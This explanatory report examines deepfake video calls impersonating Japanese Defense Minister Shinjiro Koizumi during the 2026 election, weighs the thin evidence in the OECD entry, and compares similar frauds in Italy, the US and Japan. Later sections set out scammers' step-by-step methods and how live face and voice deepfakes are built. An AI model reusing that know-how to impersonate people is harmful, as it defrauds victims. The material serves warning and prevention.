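# The fake Shinjiro Koizumi video calls and Surfshark's deepfake warning before Japan's February 2026 election

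## Background: the minister, the election and the two warnings

In late January 2026, in the first days of Japan's general election campaign, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi warned the public about fraudulent calls on the messaging app WeChat that used AI-generated video and audio to imitate him. The callers posed as his secretary and then connected victims to the fake Koizumi, according to *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning*, a 29 January entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

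In February, shortly before the vote, the cybersecurity company Surfshark warned Japanese voters about deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. It cited losses to deepfake fraud of $360 million in 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025. In November 2026, Surfshark replaced those figures with $335 million and $2.52 billion.

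Koizumi was responding to specific calls made in his name, while Surfshark was describing a worldwide trend. Surfshark's data ended in September 2025, so its figures cannot include the WeChat calls.

### The minister

Koizumi, one of Japan's most recognizable politicians, was 44 at the time of the calls and had been defense minister since 21 October 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi formed her first cabinet. His father, Junichiro Koizumi, was prime minister from 2001 to 2006. The younger Koizumi has held a parliamentary seat in Kanagawa, the prefecture just south of Tokyo, since 2009. He was environment minister from 2019 to 2021 and became agriculture minister in May 2025, during a rice shortage, with the job of lowering rice prices. He has run twice for president of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), whose leader is usually prime minister, coming third in 2024 and losing the runoff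 to Takaichi in 2025.

His work constantly produces new recordings of him. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a few days before his warning, he told reporters about a trip to Switzerland earlier that week, where he had explained Japan's defense policy to an international audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos and met his Swiss and Dutch counterparts. Japan's Ministry of Defense publishes a series of press conference transcripts in English translation, including this one, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 23, 2026* (2026). Anyone who wants to imitate him can get hours of clear speech from such routine appearances, much of it delivered straight to a camera, without breaking into anything.

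Unlike an actor or newsreader with as much footage, a defense minister has authority over people and money. On his second day in office, Koizumi spoke of carrying out his duties together with about 250,000 personnel, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Inaugural Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Wednesday, October 22, 2025* (2025). His ministry also buys equipment and services from many companies. A request from such an office can plausibly be urgent or secret, and secrecy would explain to the victim why the caller asks for discretion or will not give reasons. Hearing from a secretary first would not seem odd either, since ministers seldom place their own calls.

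The pretext for the fake calls is still current. Koizumi kept his seat in the election, and Takaichi reappointed him as defense minister on 18 February. He still held the post on 1 December 2026, when the news agency Jiji Press reported in *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026) that his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, would probably postpone a visit to Japan.

### The election

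The election was for the 465-seat House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful chamber of Japan's parliament. Reports that Takaichi planned to call it emerged on 13 January, and she confirmed the plan on 19 January. She dissolved the house on 23 January, with official campaigning to start on 27 January and voting on 8 February, according to a Kyodo news agency report in The Star, *Japan government urges social media firms to swiftly remove false election info* (2026). The 16 days between dissolution and the vote were the shortest such period since the Second World War. The LDP won 316 seats, the most any party has won in the postwar period, and Takaichi remained prime minister.

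Her main opponent was the Centrist Reform Alliance, which the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed that month. Its two leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, also became the subject of a fake.

### WeChat and Surfshark

WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, combines text messages, voice and video calls, and payments, and is close to indispensable in mainland China. Most people in Japan use LINE instead for everyday messages. WeChat's users in Japan are mainly Chinese residents, who number more than 800,000 and form the country's largest group of foreign nationals, along with Japanese people who have family, customers or colleagues in China. A scam on WeChat therefore starts with far fewer potential victims in Japan than one on LINE or by ordinary telephone, though a fraudster can also persuade a victim to install the app.

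Surfshark sells antivirus software and a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN encrypts a customer's internet traffic and routes it through the company's servers, which hides the traffic from the local network and masks the customer's location. It does not show whether the face in a video call is genuine. The company also publishes research on online risks, and the figures in its warning to Japanese voters come from its study *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), which appeared on 27 January, the day the Japanese campaign opened. Other publications often repeat such findings. The South African trade site IT-Online, for instance, attributed the January figures to "cybersecurity experts at Surfshark", which is fair but omits what the company sells.

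### Impersonation, cloned voices and live fakes

The Koizumi calls were a form of impersonation scam, in which a criminal poses as a particular person or office the victim trusts. Such scams don't require AI and are much older than deepfakes. In the "it's me" scam, which became notorious in Japan in the early 2000s, a caller pretends to be a son or grandson in trouble and asks an elderly relative for money. The caller often lets the victim supply the name.

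Impersonators can use AI voice cloning, which produces speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been posing as senior American officials, based on evidence going back to 2023. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) describes AI-generated voice messages and texts that led victims to an encrypted messaging app, where the supposed official might chat about current events, propose a meeting or ask for a wire transfer. With a voice message, the impersonator only needs the cloned voice to sound right while the message plays, and does not have to answer questions in a live conversation.

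In a live deepfake, software produces the false face or voice during the call itself, so it can answer the victim. Osaka police may have encountered one in August 2026, in a case where a supposed police officer appeared on a video call. News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams* reported in September that the police had released part of the footage and that investigators believed the person on the screen may have been someone else, with an appearance that AI had generated or altered. The police had not established how the criminals made the image.

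That case also differs from Koizumi's because a fake police officer relies on the authority of the office. The victim doesn't know what the officer should look like, so any convincing face will do. A fake Koizumi has to resemble a man the victim has seen on television many times. This is harder to do, but if it works, the victim is persuaded largely by recognizing him.

A fake in a video call can be live or prerecorded. A criminal can prepare a deepfake clip beforehand and play it into the call, but the clip cannot respond to anything the victim says. The OECD's term for the Koizumi calls, "deepfake video calls", could describe either method.

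### Taking money and changing votes

On 28 January, the second day of the campaign, the Japanese prime minister's office warned of fake websites that imitated its own and carried video clips of Takaichi, the central figure of the election. The sites invited people to make fraudulent investments and urged them to enter personal information, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Prime Minister's Office Warns of Fake Websites*. Some people had submitted their details and then contacted the authorities, but officials had not confirmed any financial loss by that day.

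In 2024, by contrast, a fake President Biden telephoned Democrats in the United States and urged them not to vote in a primary. The call, one of the opening cases in Surfshark's *Global map* (2025), was meant to keep voters at home and did not ask for money.

A fraudster can profit from a single victim and has every reason to keep the approach private so that nobody interrupts it. Someone trying to sway an election has to reach thousands of voters, which usually means working in the open or at least on a large scale. The Koizumi calls look like fraud because they involved a false secretary and a private call to one victim at a time. WeChat would also be a poor way to influence the result, since its users are largely Chinese and foreign nationals cannot vote in Japanese national elections.

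The OECD entry lists the type of harm as economic, but its AI-generated explanation also mentions a risk of election interference. The only basis it gives for that risk is thin: the calls imitated a politician during an election. Fraud in a minister's name may well damage trust in the minister as a side effect, but nothing in the entry indicates that any caller mentioned the vote.

Some fakes during the campaign did concern the parties themselves. Somebody used AI to alter a Centrist Reform Alliance campaign broadcast so that Noda and Saito appeared to dance together. By 2 February the clip had more than 1.6 million views on the social network X, according to The Star's *Japan election* (2026). It is hard to tell from the clip whether its maker meant to lose the party votes or only to get a laugh. The clip was public and about the election, and it contained no request for bank details.

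The Japanese government prepared for the vote with this kind of public material in mind. The Star reported that on 22 January the communications ministry urged large social media companies to respond quickly to requests to remove false or misleading election information. The ministry relied on a law, in force since April 2025, that requires large platforms to provide a contact point for deletion requests, disclose their deletion standards and decide swiftly. The law is much less useful against a video call between two people than against a doctored broadcast on X, because the call leaves no post for a platform to take down.

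Fraudsters were also misusing politicians' images before the election was in the news. On 7 January, almost a week before the first reports of a snap election, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's chief spokesman, warned about a fake video on YouTube. It misused footage of one of his press conferences to solicit investments in a nonexistent project, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Spokesman Warns of Fake Video Misusing His Image*. Kihara, Takaichi and Koizumi all had their images misused within a month, and the election cannot have prompted the fraud in Kihara's case. An election may make a politician's image more useful to fraudsters, because the politician appears in the media more often and an unexpected contact seems less strange, but nobody has measured that effect for Japan.

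People who study election security have reason to follow both scam deepfakes and political ones. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), a report for a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined how the threat from AI had changed in a year of more than 100 national elections. Surfshark has covered the two subjects in separate studies. Its July 2025 study counted 38 countries that had experienced election deepfakes since 2021, and its January 2026 study covered money lost to fraud. When the company addressed Japanese voters in February, it cited the fraud figures. Those figures measure what victims paid to criminals and don't show how likely a fake is to mislead anyone about a candidate.

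## Establishing what happened in the Koizumi calls

Searches in Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean found only one account of the Koizumi calls, which consists of two short AI-generated paragraphs in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Koizumi's own statement and a Japanese press report of it very likely exist, because the OECD's text mentions a public warning and an article, but the searches found neither. The text only paraphrases the warning and does not identify the article.

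### The order of events

The fake secretary contacted the victim on WeChat and put them through to the fake Koizumi. Reports of the calls followed, the police became involved and Koizumi warned the public. All of this had happened by 29 January, the date of the OECD entry.

Some of these steps are vague. Koizumi issued his warning "after reports of fraudulent calls", which could mean that recipients rang his office to check, that they went to the police, or that he heard of the calls in some other way. "Police involvement" could mean anything from a request for advice to a criminal investigation, and it may have begun before or after his warning. The summary refers to "individuals" posing as the secretary, which suggests more than one impersonator, though the wording may be loose.

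The calls are undated. The entry places them during an election, but official campaigning had begun only two days before the entry appeared, so the first calls may well have come before the campaign.

### What comes from Koizumi, what comes from the press and what is missing

The only thing in the entry that can be attributed to Koizumi himself is his public warning about the calls. He was both a minister and a candidate that week. If he gave the warning to reporters at the ministry, it should be in the ministry's press conference transcripts, but if he gave it as a candidate, it is more likely to be on his X account or his office's website.

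The remaining details presumably come from a news organization: the use of WeChat, the fake secretary, the AI-generated video and audio, the police involvement, and the calls to more than one person. Koizumi may have supplied some of these too, but the summary doesn't separate his statements from a journalist's findings.

Most of the other basic questions remain open.

| Question | What the OECD entry contains |
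|---|---|
| How many people received calls? | "Multiple people", with no number |
| Who were they? | Only the labels "consumers" and "general public" |
| What did the callers ask for? | No request |
| Did anyone lose money? | No reported loss, though the harm type is "Economic/Property" |
| Is there a suspect? | None |
| How did anyone establish the use of AI? | No recording, test or expert opinion |
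| What language did the callers speak? | No information |

Journalists may have reported details that are missing here, and a missing detail doesn't show that nothing happened. This matters most for losses. Jiji Press covered two other frauds that misused politicians' images that month, and reported on losses both times. There were no reports of losses from the fake investment video of Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara, according to *Japan Govt Spokesman Warns of Fake Video Misusing His Image*. *Japan Prime Minister's Office Warns of Fake Websites* reported no confirmed loss from the fake sites, but this was provisional, because an official at the Cabinet Public Affairs Office thought more of them existed. There is no similar information about the Koizumi calls. Perhaps nobody paid anything, or perhaps a victim paid a great deal and had not yet gone to the police.

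It is also uncertain whether the criminals used AI. Koizumi knew that he had not made the calls, but that could not tell him how the criminals had produced the picture. They might have generated it with AI or replayed genuine footage, perhaps with a cloned voice. Investigators would want a recording to tell these apart, and even that may not be enough. News On Japan reported that Osaka police had footage of their fake officer and still could not be sure which it was. An AI-generated Koizumi is entirely plausible, but the OECD entry's only support for the claim is that the article contained it.

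### How far to trust the OECD entry

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs its monitor as an incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms usually compiled from news articles. It states on each entry that readers should not report the content as the official view of the organization or its member countries, so writing that "the OECD found" something about the Koizumi calls gives the claim more authority than it has.

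The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It classes the Koizumi calls as an incident because multiple people received suspicious calls, which it counts as "realized" harm. The explanation also cites a violation of rights but doesn't mention money, so neither the incident label nor the economic harm type is evidence that anyone paid.

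The classification as incident or hazard can also differ between articles about the same case. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials*, an entry about a case from the summer of 2025, lists its source articles, each with its own AI-generated assessment. One headline appears twice, from two outlets. One copy is classed as a hazard because no direct harm had occurred. The other is classed as an incident, although its assessment also includes a statement that no direct harm had occurred.

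More seriously, that entry's summary names the wrong man. The impostor posed as Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state at the time, not Antony Blinken. The Associated Press obtained a State Department cable of 3 July 2025 that set out the case to all American embassies and consulates. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) describes attempts to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor through text messages, voicemail and the encrypted messaging app Signal. The separate AI Incident Database also names Rubio in *インシデント 1141* ("Incident 1141"), although the Japanese text of that page is a machine translation.

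The OECD's system also had access to the correct name, since five of the 15 articles listed under its summary have Rubio's name in the headline. Nine others refer only to the secretary of state or the "US secretary of state". The AI most likely filled in the name it associated with the office, which Blinken had held until January 2025.

The same mistake is unlikely with Koizumi's name. He had been defense minister for only three months, so a system that filled in the name from memory would probably have picked one of his predecessors.

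Another fault in the Rubio entry is more relevant to the Koizumi calls, because the OECD summary states guesses as facts. Six of the Japanese headlines mention a motive, and all six end with the particle *ka*, which here marks as conjecture the claim that the impostor was after confidential information. The summary says that obtaining such information "was" the aim. The headline that appears twice also presents the AI-generated voice as conjecture, and the summary omits that doubt too, although several other outlets had reported the use of AI as fact.

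If the same thing happened in January 2026, Koizumi may have said only that he suspected AI, or his office may have said that the calls were probably an attempt at fraud. Either statement could have led to the current summary, so the original report matters. A reader can catch the wrong name in the Rubio story by looking at the headlines further down the page, and can trace that story back to a government cable, but the Koizumi story can't be traced past the summary. A Japanese news report from 28 to 31 January, or the warning itself, would show who first attributed the calls to AI and how sure they were. It might also answer some of the questions in the table.

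### Possible motives

Money is the most likely motive. The OECD entry describes the calls as fraudulent and as a scam, and the perpetrators of both January frauds that Jiji reported sought investments. But there is no known request for money in the Koizumi calls, so the case for this motive rests on their resemblance to other crimes. The word "scam" may also have come from the AI rather than the journalist.

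Someone impersonating a defense minister might also want information, such as documents, contacts or access to an account. That was reportedly the purpose of the Rubio messages, according to the AI Incident Database, and the recipients held offices that made them valuable targets. Other impersonators of American officials have targeted a wider range of people. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a December warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists officials' relatives and personal acquaintances among the targets.

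Knowing who received the Koizumi calls would therefore help a great deal. If the recipients were mostly retired people or shopkeepers, money would be the obvious motive. If they were ministry staff or defense contractors, there would be a serious possibility that the callers were after information, though a contractor is also a good person to ask for a large payment. The OECD entry lists consumers and the general public as those affected, whereas the Rubio entry lists government. This favors money, but only slightly, because the labels are so unreliable.

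There is less evidence that the callers wanted to embarrass anyone. A hoaxer trying to humiliate Koizumi or a prominent person who fell for the fake would need an audience, and would usually get one by publishing a recording. The entry contains no mention of a published recording, though one could still surface and make this motive more plausible.

Election interference is the weakest explanation for the calls, because private calls reach so few voters. The fakes that targeted voters in this election were made for mass audiences. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which draws on reporting by the Japan Times, describes a video that placed two party leaders beside a communist-style red logo. It also describes a YouTube channel, with almost six million views, on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics.

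The election may still have given the callers a pretext, since a candidate's secretary might plausibly call a supporter to ask for a donation. In that case, the callers would have been using the election to get money, with no interest in the vote itself. Showing interference would require evidence of what the false Koizumi said about parties, candidates or voting.

### Who was behind the calls

The OECD entry does not name a suspect, group or country, and the use of WeChat is not evidence that the Chinese state was involved. The app is popular among Chinese residents of Japan, so it is an obvious choice for a fraudster of any nationality who wants to defraud them. Similarly, the Rubio impostor used Signal, which an American nonprofit develops, but this does not suggest that the US government was behind the messages.

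A state could still have been behind the calls, but the choice of app is very weak evidence of who made them. The registration details of the WeChat accounts, the language and accent of the false secretary, or the destination of any payment would be better evidence, but the entry contains none of these.

In a separate operation during the same election, about 400 China-linked social media accounts used generative AI to spread disinformation about Prime Minister Takaichi, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026). This summary is also AI-generated, so it calls for the same caution, and "China-linked" is a looser description than "state-run". It describes AI-generated images and coordinated posts about the prime minister, but does not mention Koizumi, WeChat or video calls. Linking this operation to the Koizumi calls would require evidence of something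 they shared, such as an account, a payment or a person, and neither entry contains any.

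## How a fake call from an official is carried out

The only known account of the Koizumi calls ends when the fake secretary puts the victim through to the fake minister. Other frauds show what tends to happen before and after that point. The closest parallel is a fraud in Italy a year earlier, in which criminals impersonated another defense minister and people posing as his staff made the first contact.

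### The Crosetto case

In early February 2025, people posing as the Italian defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff called some of Italy's richest business people. They asked for about €1 million to free Italian journalists who they falsely said had been kidnapped in the Middle East. The targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, the Prada co-founder Patrizio Bertelli and Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate who once owned the football club Inter Milan, according to *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025).

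Crosetto learned of the calls on 4 February, when a friend in business asked why the minister's secretary had called to ask for the friend's mobile number. Then he was contacted by an entrepreneur he did not know, who had spoken to someone he believed was Crosetto and had wired a large sum to an account supplied by a "General Giovanni Montalbano". Crosetto told the entrepreneur it was a scam, alerted the authorities and described what had happened on X on 6 February.

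Moratti made two transfers totaling almost €1 million. By 12 February, prosecutors in Milan had found the money in a Dutch account and frozen it, and he was the only confirmed victim, the news agency LaPresse (2025) reported. Investigators suspected two Dutch nationals. The callers allegedly asked Moratti for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025).

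The gang divided up the roles. ANSA (2025) reported, after investigators had finished taking statements, that some targets spoke to the fake minister and others to the fake general or supposed members of staff. For most targets, the gang had to imitate only the minister's voice.

### Choosing the target

The Italian callers targeted people who could raise a million euros quickly and would not be very surprised by a call from a minister. Recent news made the story believable. Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist, had come home in January after the Italian government secured her release from Tehran's Evin prison, where she had spent about a month.

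A secret appeal on behalf of hostages suited Moratti especially well because it was close to what he already did. He had long helped to pay for the war hospitals of his friend Gino Strada, and he believed that charity should stay private, according to la Repubblica's *Moratti defrauded by fake Crosetto, the perfect trap for the oilman* (2025). The criminals may not have known this. They tried many wealthy people, and perhaps the one who was used to giving privately was the one who paid.

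Impersonators can also find targets in a stolen address book. In spring 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, contacted politicians and executives, apparently after getting the contacts from her personal phone (SecurityWeek, *Impostor Uses AI to Impersonate Rubio and Contact Foreign and US Officials*, 2025). People in Wiles's contacts would have had some reason to expect a call from her.

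Victims cannot see this preparation, but they may later notice that the caller knows a surprising amount about them. Many people take this as a sign that the caller is genuine, although it shows only that the caller has obtained the information. In August 2026 Tobila Systems, a Japanese company that sells protection against nuisance calls, surveyed 360 people who had received a suspicious call from a supposed police officer. Among the reasons for believing the caller, 54% of answers mentioned that he knew personal details such as the person's name and address, according to Umebayashi (2026), in *「NTT」名乗る電話、転送先は“警察”* ("A call from 'NTT', transferred to the 'police'").

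### Why an aide comes first

Few people know what a minister's secretary looks or sounds like, so a criminal can play the part in his own voice. He can explain the request, answer questions and judge whether the victim is likely to pay. By the time the fake minister comes on, the victim is expecting him and knows what he will want, so he only has to greet the victim and confirm the request. Keeping a fake Koizumi on the call for half a minute instead of twenty minutes leaves far fewer chances for a mistake.

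The fake aide also lets the criminals learn early that an attempt will fail. At the drug company Menarini, a supposed assistant of Crosetto's spoke of "national security matters" and said the Republic would be grateful. One of the owners could easily reach the real minister, so her staff grew suspicious. Armani's office asked the ministry for a written request, which never came. These details come from nss magazine's *A "fake minister" tried in vain to scam Giorgio Armani* (2025), a fashion magazine's summary of other outlets' reporting, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, both attempts seem to have failed while the aide was making contact, so the quality of the imitated voice made no difference.

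This may also explain why the false secretary wanted a mobile number. With it, the gang could bypass the target's staff, who were most likely to ask for paperwork. The friend who rang Crosetto had found the request odd, and in his post on X the minister called it absurd because he already had his friend's number.

Japanese fake police scams use a similar handover, though the first caller usually claims to be from another organization. Shimane Prefecture's *ニセ警官詐欺にご注意ください！* (2026) ("Beware of fake police officer fraud!") describes a caller from a "mobile phone company" who told the victim that somebody had taken out a phone contract in their name. A uniformed man from the "Osaka police" then took over on a video call. INTERNET Watch's *「警察のサイトで逮捕状を確認して」は詐欺！ 本物そっくりの偽サイトに注意* (2026) ("'Check your arrest warrant on the police site' is a scam!") describes a case from late August 2026, in which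 a "post office" caller told a Tokyo woman in her fifties that a parcel sent in her name contained illegal drugs. The caller directed her to a supposed police website, and from there to a video call with an "officer".

Investment fraudsters also pose as assistants. Fukui Prefecture's *ふくいの消費生活* (2026) ("Consumer life in Fukui") warns of a case that began with an advertisement for a celebrity's free investment seminar. When the victim signed up on a messaging app, someone claiming to be the celebrity's assistant made contact.

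In a recording published by Tobila Systems, the first caller, a man claiming to be from the "NTT customer center", confirmed the victim's name and date of birth, then said that a phone registered to the victim was sending spam. While chatting, he found out whether the victim was working from home and whether the children were there. He dictated an eight-digit "official document number" and transferred the call to a "police station" in Niigata, where a supposed officer asked for the victim's driver's license number.

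Because the first caller transfers the victim to the supposed police station, the victim never looks up or dials the station's number. The person in the recording pointed out that NTT's customer center doesn't normally transfer people to the police. The "officer" became aggressive and ended with a threat involving the victim's children.

Callers can make a phone display the real number of a police station. Kyoto Prefecture's police explain in *スプーフィング・・・って何？* (2026) ("What is spoofing?") that a victim cannot spot the forgery by looking at the number. The Italian gang reportedly displayed Rome numbers, including some that belonged to Crosetto's staff.

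### The official appears

The fake official removes any doubt the victim still has after dealing with the aide. A familiar face or voice does this quickly, and the fake official can then claim to be busy and send the victim back to the staff. In the entrepreneur's case, the "general" supplied the bank account.

Fake police officers also show an identity card briefly, for the same purpose. Japan's National Police Agency has published footage of a call in which "Prosecutor Ishino" of the Osaka prosecutors' office held a card up to the camera and remarked that it would be hard to see if it was out of focus. Kashiwamura (2025) used an AI system to analyze the call in *AI ビデオ通話分析が明らかにする「ニセ警察詐欺」の心理操作構造* ("The structure of psychological manipulation in fake police fraud, as revealed by AI analysis of video calls"). The system interpreted the remark as a way to hurry the victim past a forged document.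 This is plausible, but it is a guess about the man's motives based on one recording. A criminal could similarly blame a poor deepfake on the connection.

A victim might notice that the official only repeats what the aide has already said, or that the aide steps in whenever the victim asks an unexpected question. But real ministers also speak briefly and have staff with them, so neither sign is strong evidence that the call is fake.

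### How a live deepfake works

A live deepfake starts with an actor in front of a camera. Software finds the actor's face in each video frame and tracks points such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. It uses these points to work out which way the head is turned, how far the mouth is open and where the actor is looking.

A neural network then draws the target's face with the actor's pose and expression. In one common design, an encoder reduces a picture of a face to a set of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. One encoder is trained on both the actor and the target, but each person has a separate decoder. The numbers come to represent pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder is trained to draw one person's features. To produce the fake, the software passes the actor's encoded face to the target's decoder, which draws the target with the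 actor's expression. Other designs need no separate training for each target. They take the target's features from one or more photographs and combine them with the actor's movements.

The software then blends the new face into the frame and adjusts the skin color and edges. In a simple face replacement, the hair, neck and hands are still the actor's, so it helps if the actor resembles the target in build and haircut.

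The voice needs a separate process. Voice conversion software takes the actor's speech in short slices, separates the sounds and intonation from the qualities that make the voice recognizable, and rebuilds the speech with the target's vocal qualities. The words, the rhythm and often much of the accent remain the actor's, so a fake Koizumi would need an actor who can talk like a Japanese politician or one who says very little. The alternative is to generate speech from typed text. The actor then doesn't have to perform, but a person or program has to compose each answer before the software can turn it into speech.

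Both processes have to keep up with a live conversation. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and software that cannot keep up produces a jerky picture. Voice software converts speech better when it can process a little of what comes next, so longer slices of sound seem more natural but arrive later. The lips also have to match the words, so whichever is ready first, picture or sound, must wait for the other. This processing and waiting add to the ordinary delay of the connection. People usually answer within a fraction of a second in conversation and notice a longer pause, but on a video call most will blame the network, so the criminals only have to keep the delay within what a bad connection could explain.

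The amount of material an impersonator needs depends on the method. Some systems can animate a face from one photograph, but they have to fill in anything it doesn't show, such as the teeth or the side of the head. Footage from many angles gives a better result. For voices, Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that a three-second recording was enough for a recognizable imitation. Longer recordings help capture how a person varies pitch and emphasis. A minister's regular press conferences provide enough footage and speech for these methods.

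In September 2026, News On Japan described a demonstration that the security company Trend Micro supervised for Japanese television. A television announcer appeared to be speaking until the camera view widened to show a different man. The artificial face had reproduced his head movements, blinking and mouth movements in real time. This shows that convincing live face replacement is possible, but the makers of the demonstration chose its conditions, and the report does not give a measurement of delay. The report also does not cover voices, but the FBI's IC3 warned in December 2025 that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to a genuine call from a known contact.

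### Playing a prepared clip

A prepared clip avoids most of these difficulties because the criminals can spend hours correcting faults and discarding bad versions, and there is no processing delay during the call. But the fake minister in the clip cannot answer questions. A fake aide can hide this by doing the talking, announcing that the minister has only a moment, or saying that the sound has failed.

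Even a silent video call may convince a victim. In July 2026 a woman in her fifties in Busan, South Korea, began exchanging messages on TikTok with someone posing as the actor Lee Jung-jae. On a video call he showed his face without speaking, then turned the camera toward what seemed to be other actors. She told Kim (2026), in *"실제 인물처럼" 또 AI 악용 범죄* ("'Like the real person': another crime using AI"), that this was why she believed him. She later paid more than 58 million won in supposed delivery costs for a safe full of cash. The video may have been live or prepared in advance. A silent call needs no voice conversion and makes using a prepared clip much more practical.

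The method the Italian gang used for Crosetto's voice is unclear. D'Alessandro mentions both a prerecorded message and software that altered a speaker's voice in real time. Answers to unexpected questions would suggest the real-time software, but either method could have produced a few sentences of greeting while the general handled everything else.

### The move to a private channel

Criminals often move the victim to a different app before the fake official appears. In the campaign IC3 described, the impostors opened with a subject the victim knew well and asked almost immediately to switch to an app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There, the criminals can choose the name and picture the victim sees. The switch also moves the conversation off office email, where colleagues might read it.

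Some impostors use the request to change platforms to get into the victim's accounts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior officials were sending malicious links under this pretext. In a newer version, the impostor asks the victim to approve an app's access to an account. The app keeps that access even after the victim changes the password, as the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) explains.

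The Koizumi calls came through WeChat, so the criminals may not have needed to move the victim to another platform. It is in itself unusual for a minister's office to make first contact through a personal messaging account.

Keeping the victim from talking to other people is just as important. A woman in her thirties in the Kansai region told Japanese television that in June 2026 a fake fraud investigator calling himself "Inoue" forbade her to tell family, friends, colleagues or neighbors about the case. When she asked about a lawyer, he discouraged that too. The call lasted more than an hour, and she said he never stumbled over his words. She became suspicious because the callers kept asking for personal information, and hung up before losing any money.

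The Nagano Prefectural Police report *令和７年７月末の電話でお金詐欺(特殊詐欺)等発生傾向* (2025) ("Trends in telephone fraud to the end of July 2025") says that some fake officers tell victims to stay in a hotel to protect confidentiality or to report in every two hours. The prefecture recorded 58 fake police cases in the first seven months of 2025, 46 more than in the same period of 2024, with an average loss of about ¥8.3 million.

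The criminals may still leave the victim alone for a while. "Prosecutor Ishino" ended his call by promising to ring again. The AI in Kashiwamura's study rated this as the greatest danger sign, because waiting for the next call increases the tension and cuts the victim off from outside advice. But a break also gives the victim time to ring someone else, so it probably helps the criminals only if they have already persuaded the victim to keep quiet.

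### The request

A good pretext includes an answer to the victim's likely objections, such as a promise to return the money, which lets the victim think of the payment as temporary. Moratti and the others might have wondered why the Italian state needed private money, so the callers promised that the Bank of Italy would repay them. The fake Osaka officer in the Shimane case told the victim to transfer an account's whole balance for examination and said the police would return it afterward.

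A far larger fraud in February 2026 worked on the same principle. Paolo Molesini, then president of the Italian bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and said technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. A man who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer Molesini knew personally, then called and offered to act as intermediary. Emails seemingly from Nastasi's firm supplied the account details. Molesini asked the bank's finance director to proceed, and about €95 million left the bank. This account comes from Corriere della Sera's reporting on the investigation, as cited in Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026) ("The €36 million fraud on Fideuram bank seems to come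 from a film").

The criminals imitated the intermediary's voice but impersonated the chief executive, whose authority mattered most, only in writing. Each message seemed to confirm the others, although the same gang sent them all.

IC3's list of requests includes some that aren't for money, such as copies of passports, introductions to the victim's associates, and authentication codes that let the criminals copy the victim's contact list. An introduction helps the criminals because the next target hears about the false official from someone they know. The callers may also flatter the victim with talk of a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board.

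The victim has the best chance of recognizing the fraud when the caller makes the request, because the request is usually more suspicious than the fake face. Defense ministers do not phone private citizens to collect ransom money, and central banks do not reimburse people who pay it.

### The payment

Finally, the callers try to move the money out of reach before anyone objects. The gang that imitated Crosetto gave at least some targets details of a Hong Kong account, while Moratti's money turned up in the Netherlands. Fideuram's transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong. A bank in China returned €40 million immediately, and investigators recovered more through a bank in Portugal, but €36 million was still missing in September 2026 and had probably gone into bitcoin. By then, Milan prosecutors were also investigating the cases of two other financial institutions that had lost a total of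 €26 million to cloned voices and false emails, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *CEO Fraud* (2026).

The account can reveal the fraud, because a ministry has no reason to take payment through a private account in another country. A victim who asks a bank employee about it is consulting someone the callers have not misled. A second request for money is another warning sign. After the woman in Busan paid, the supposed actor asked for money for a customs certificate and then for further costs.

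The main cases differ greatly in how much the criminals relied on AI.

| Case | Date | Channel | Use of AI | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosetto | February 2025 | Telephone | Imitated voice | Almost €1 million paid, then blocked |
| Rubio | June 2025 | Text, Signal, voicemail | Imitated voice | No known loss |
| US officials in the FBI's December 2025 alert | Since 2023 | Text, then encrypted apps | Voice messages | No total given |
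| Executives of Japanese companies | Mid-December 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Email, then chat groups | None needed | About ¥540 million |
| Fideuram | February 2026 | WhatsApp, telephone, email | Cloned voice of a lawyer | About €95 million sent, €36 million missing |
| Osaka police recording | August 2026 | Video call | Suspected false face | No sum reported |

### What AI adds to an old method

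Criminals imitated defense ministers on video before they had usable live deepfakes. Starting in 2015, a gang posed as France's defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. On some video calls, one member wore a silicone mask of Le Drian. The gang took more than €50 million. In 2025, the gang that posed as Crosetto used almost the same story, with a synthetic voice instead of a mask.

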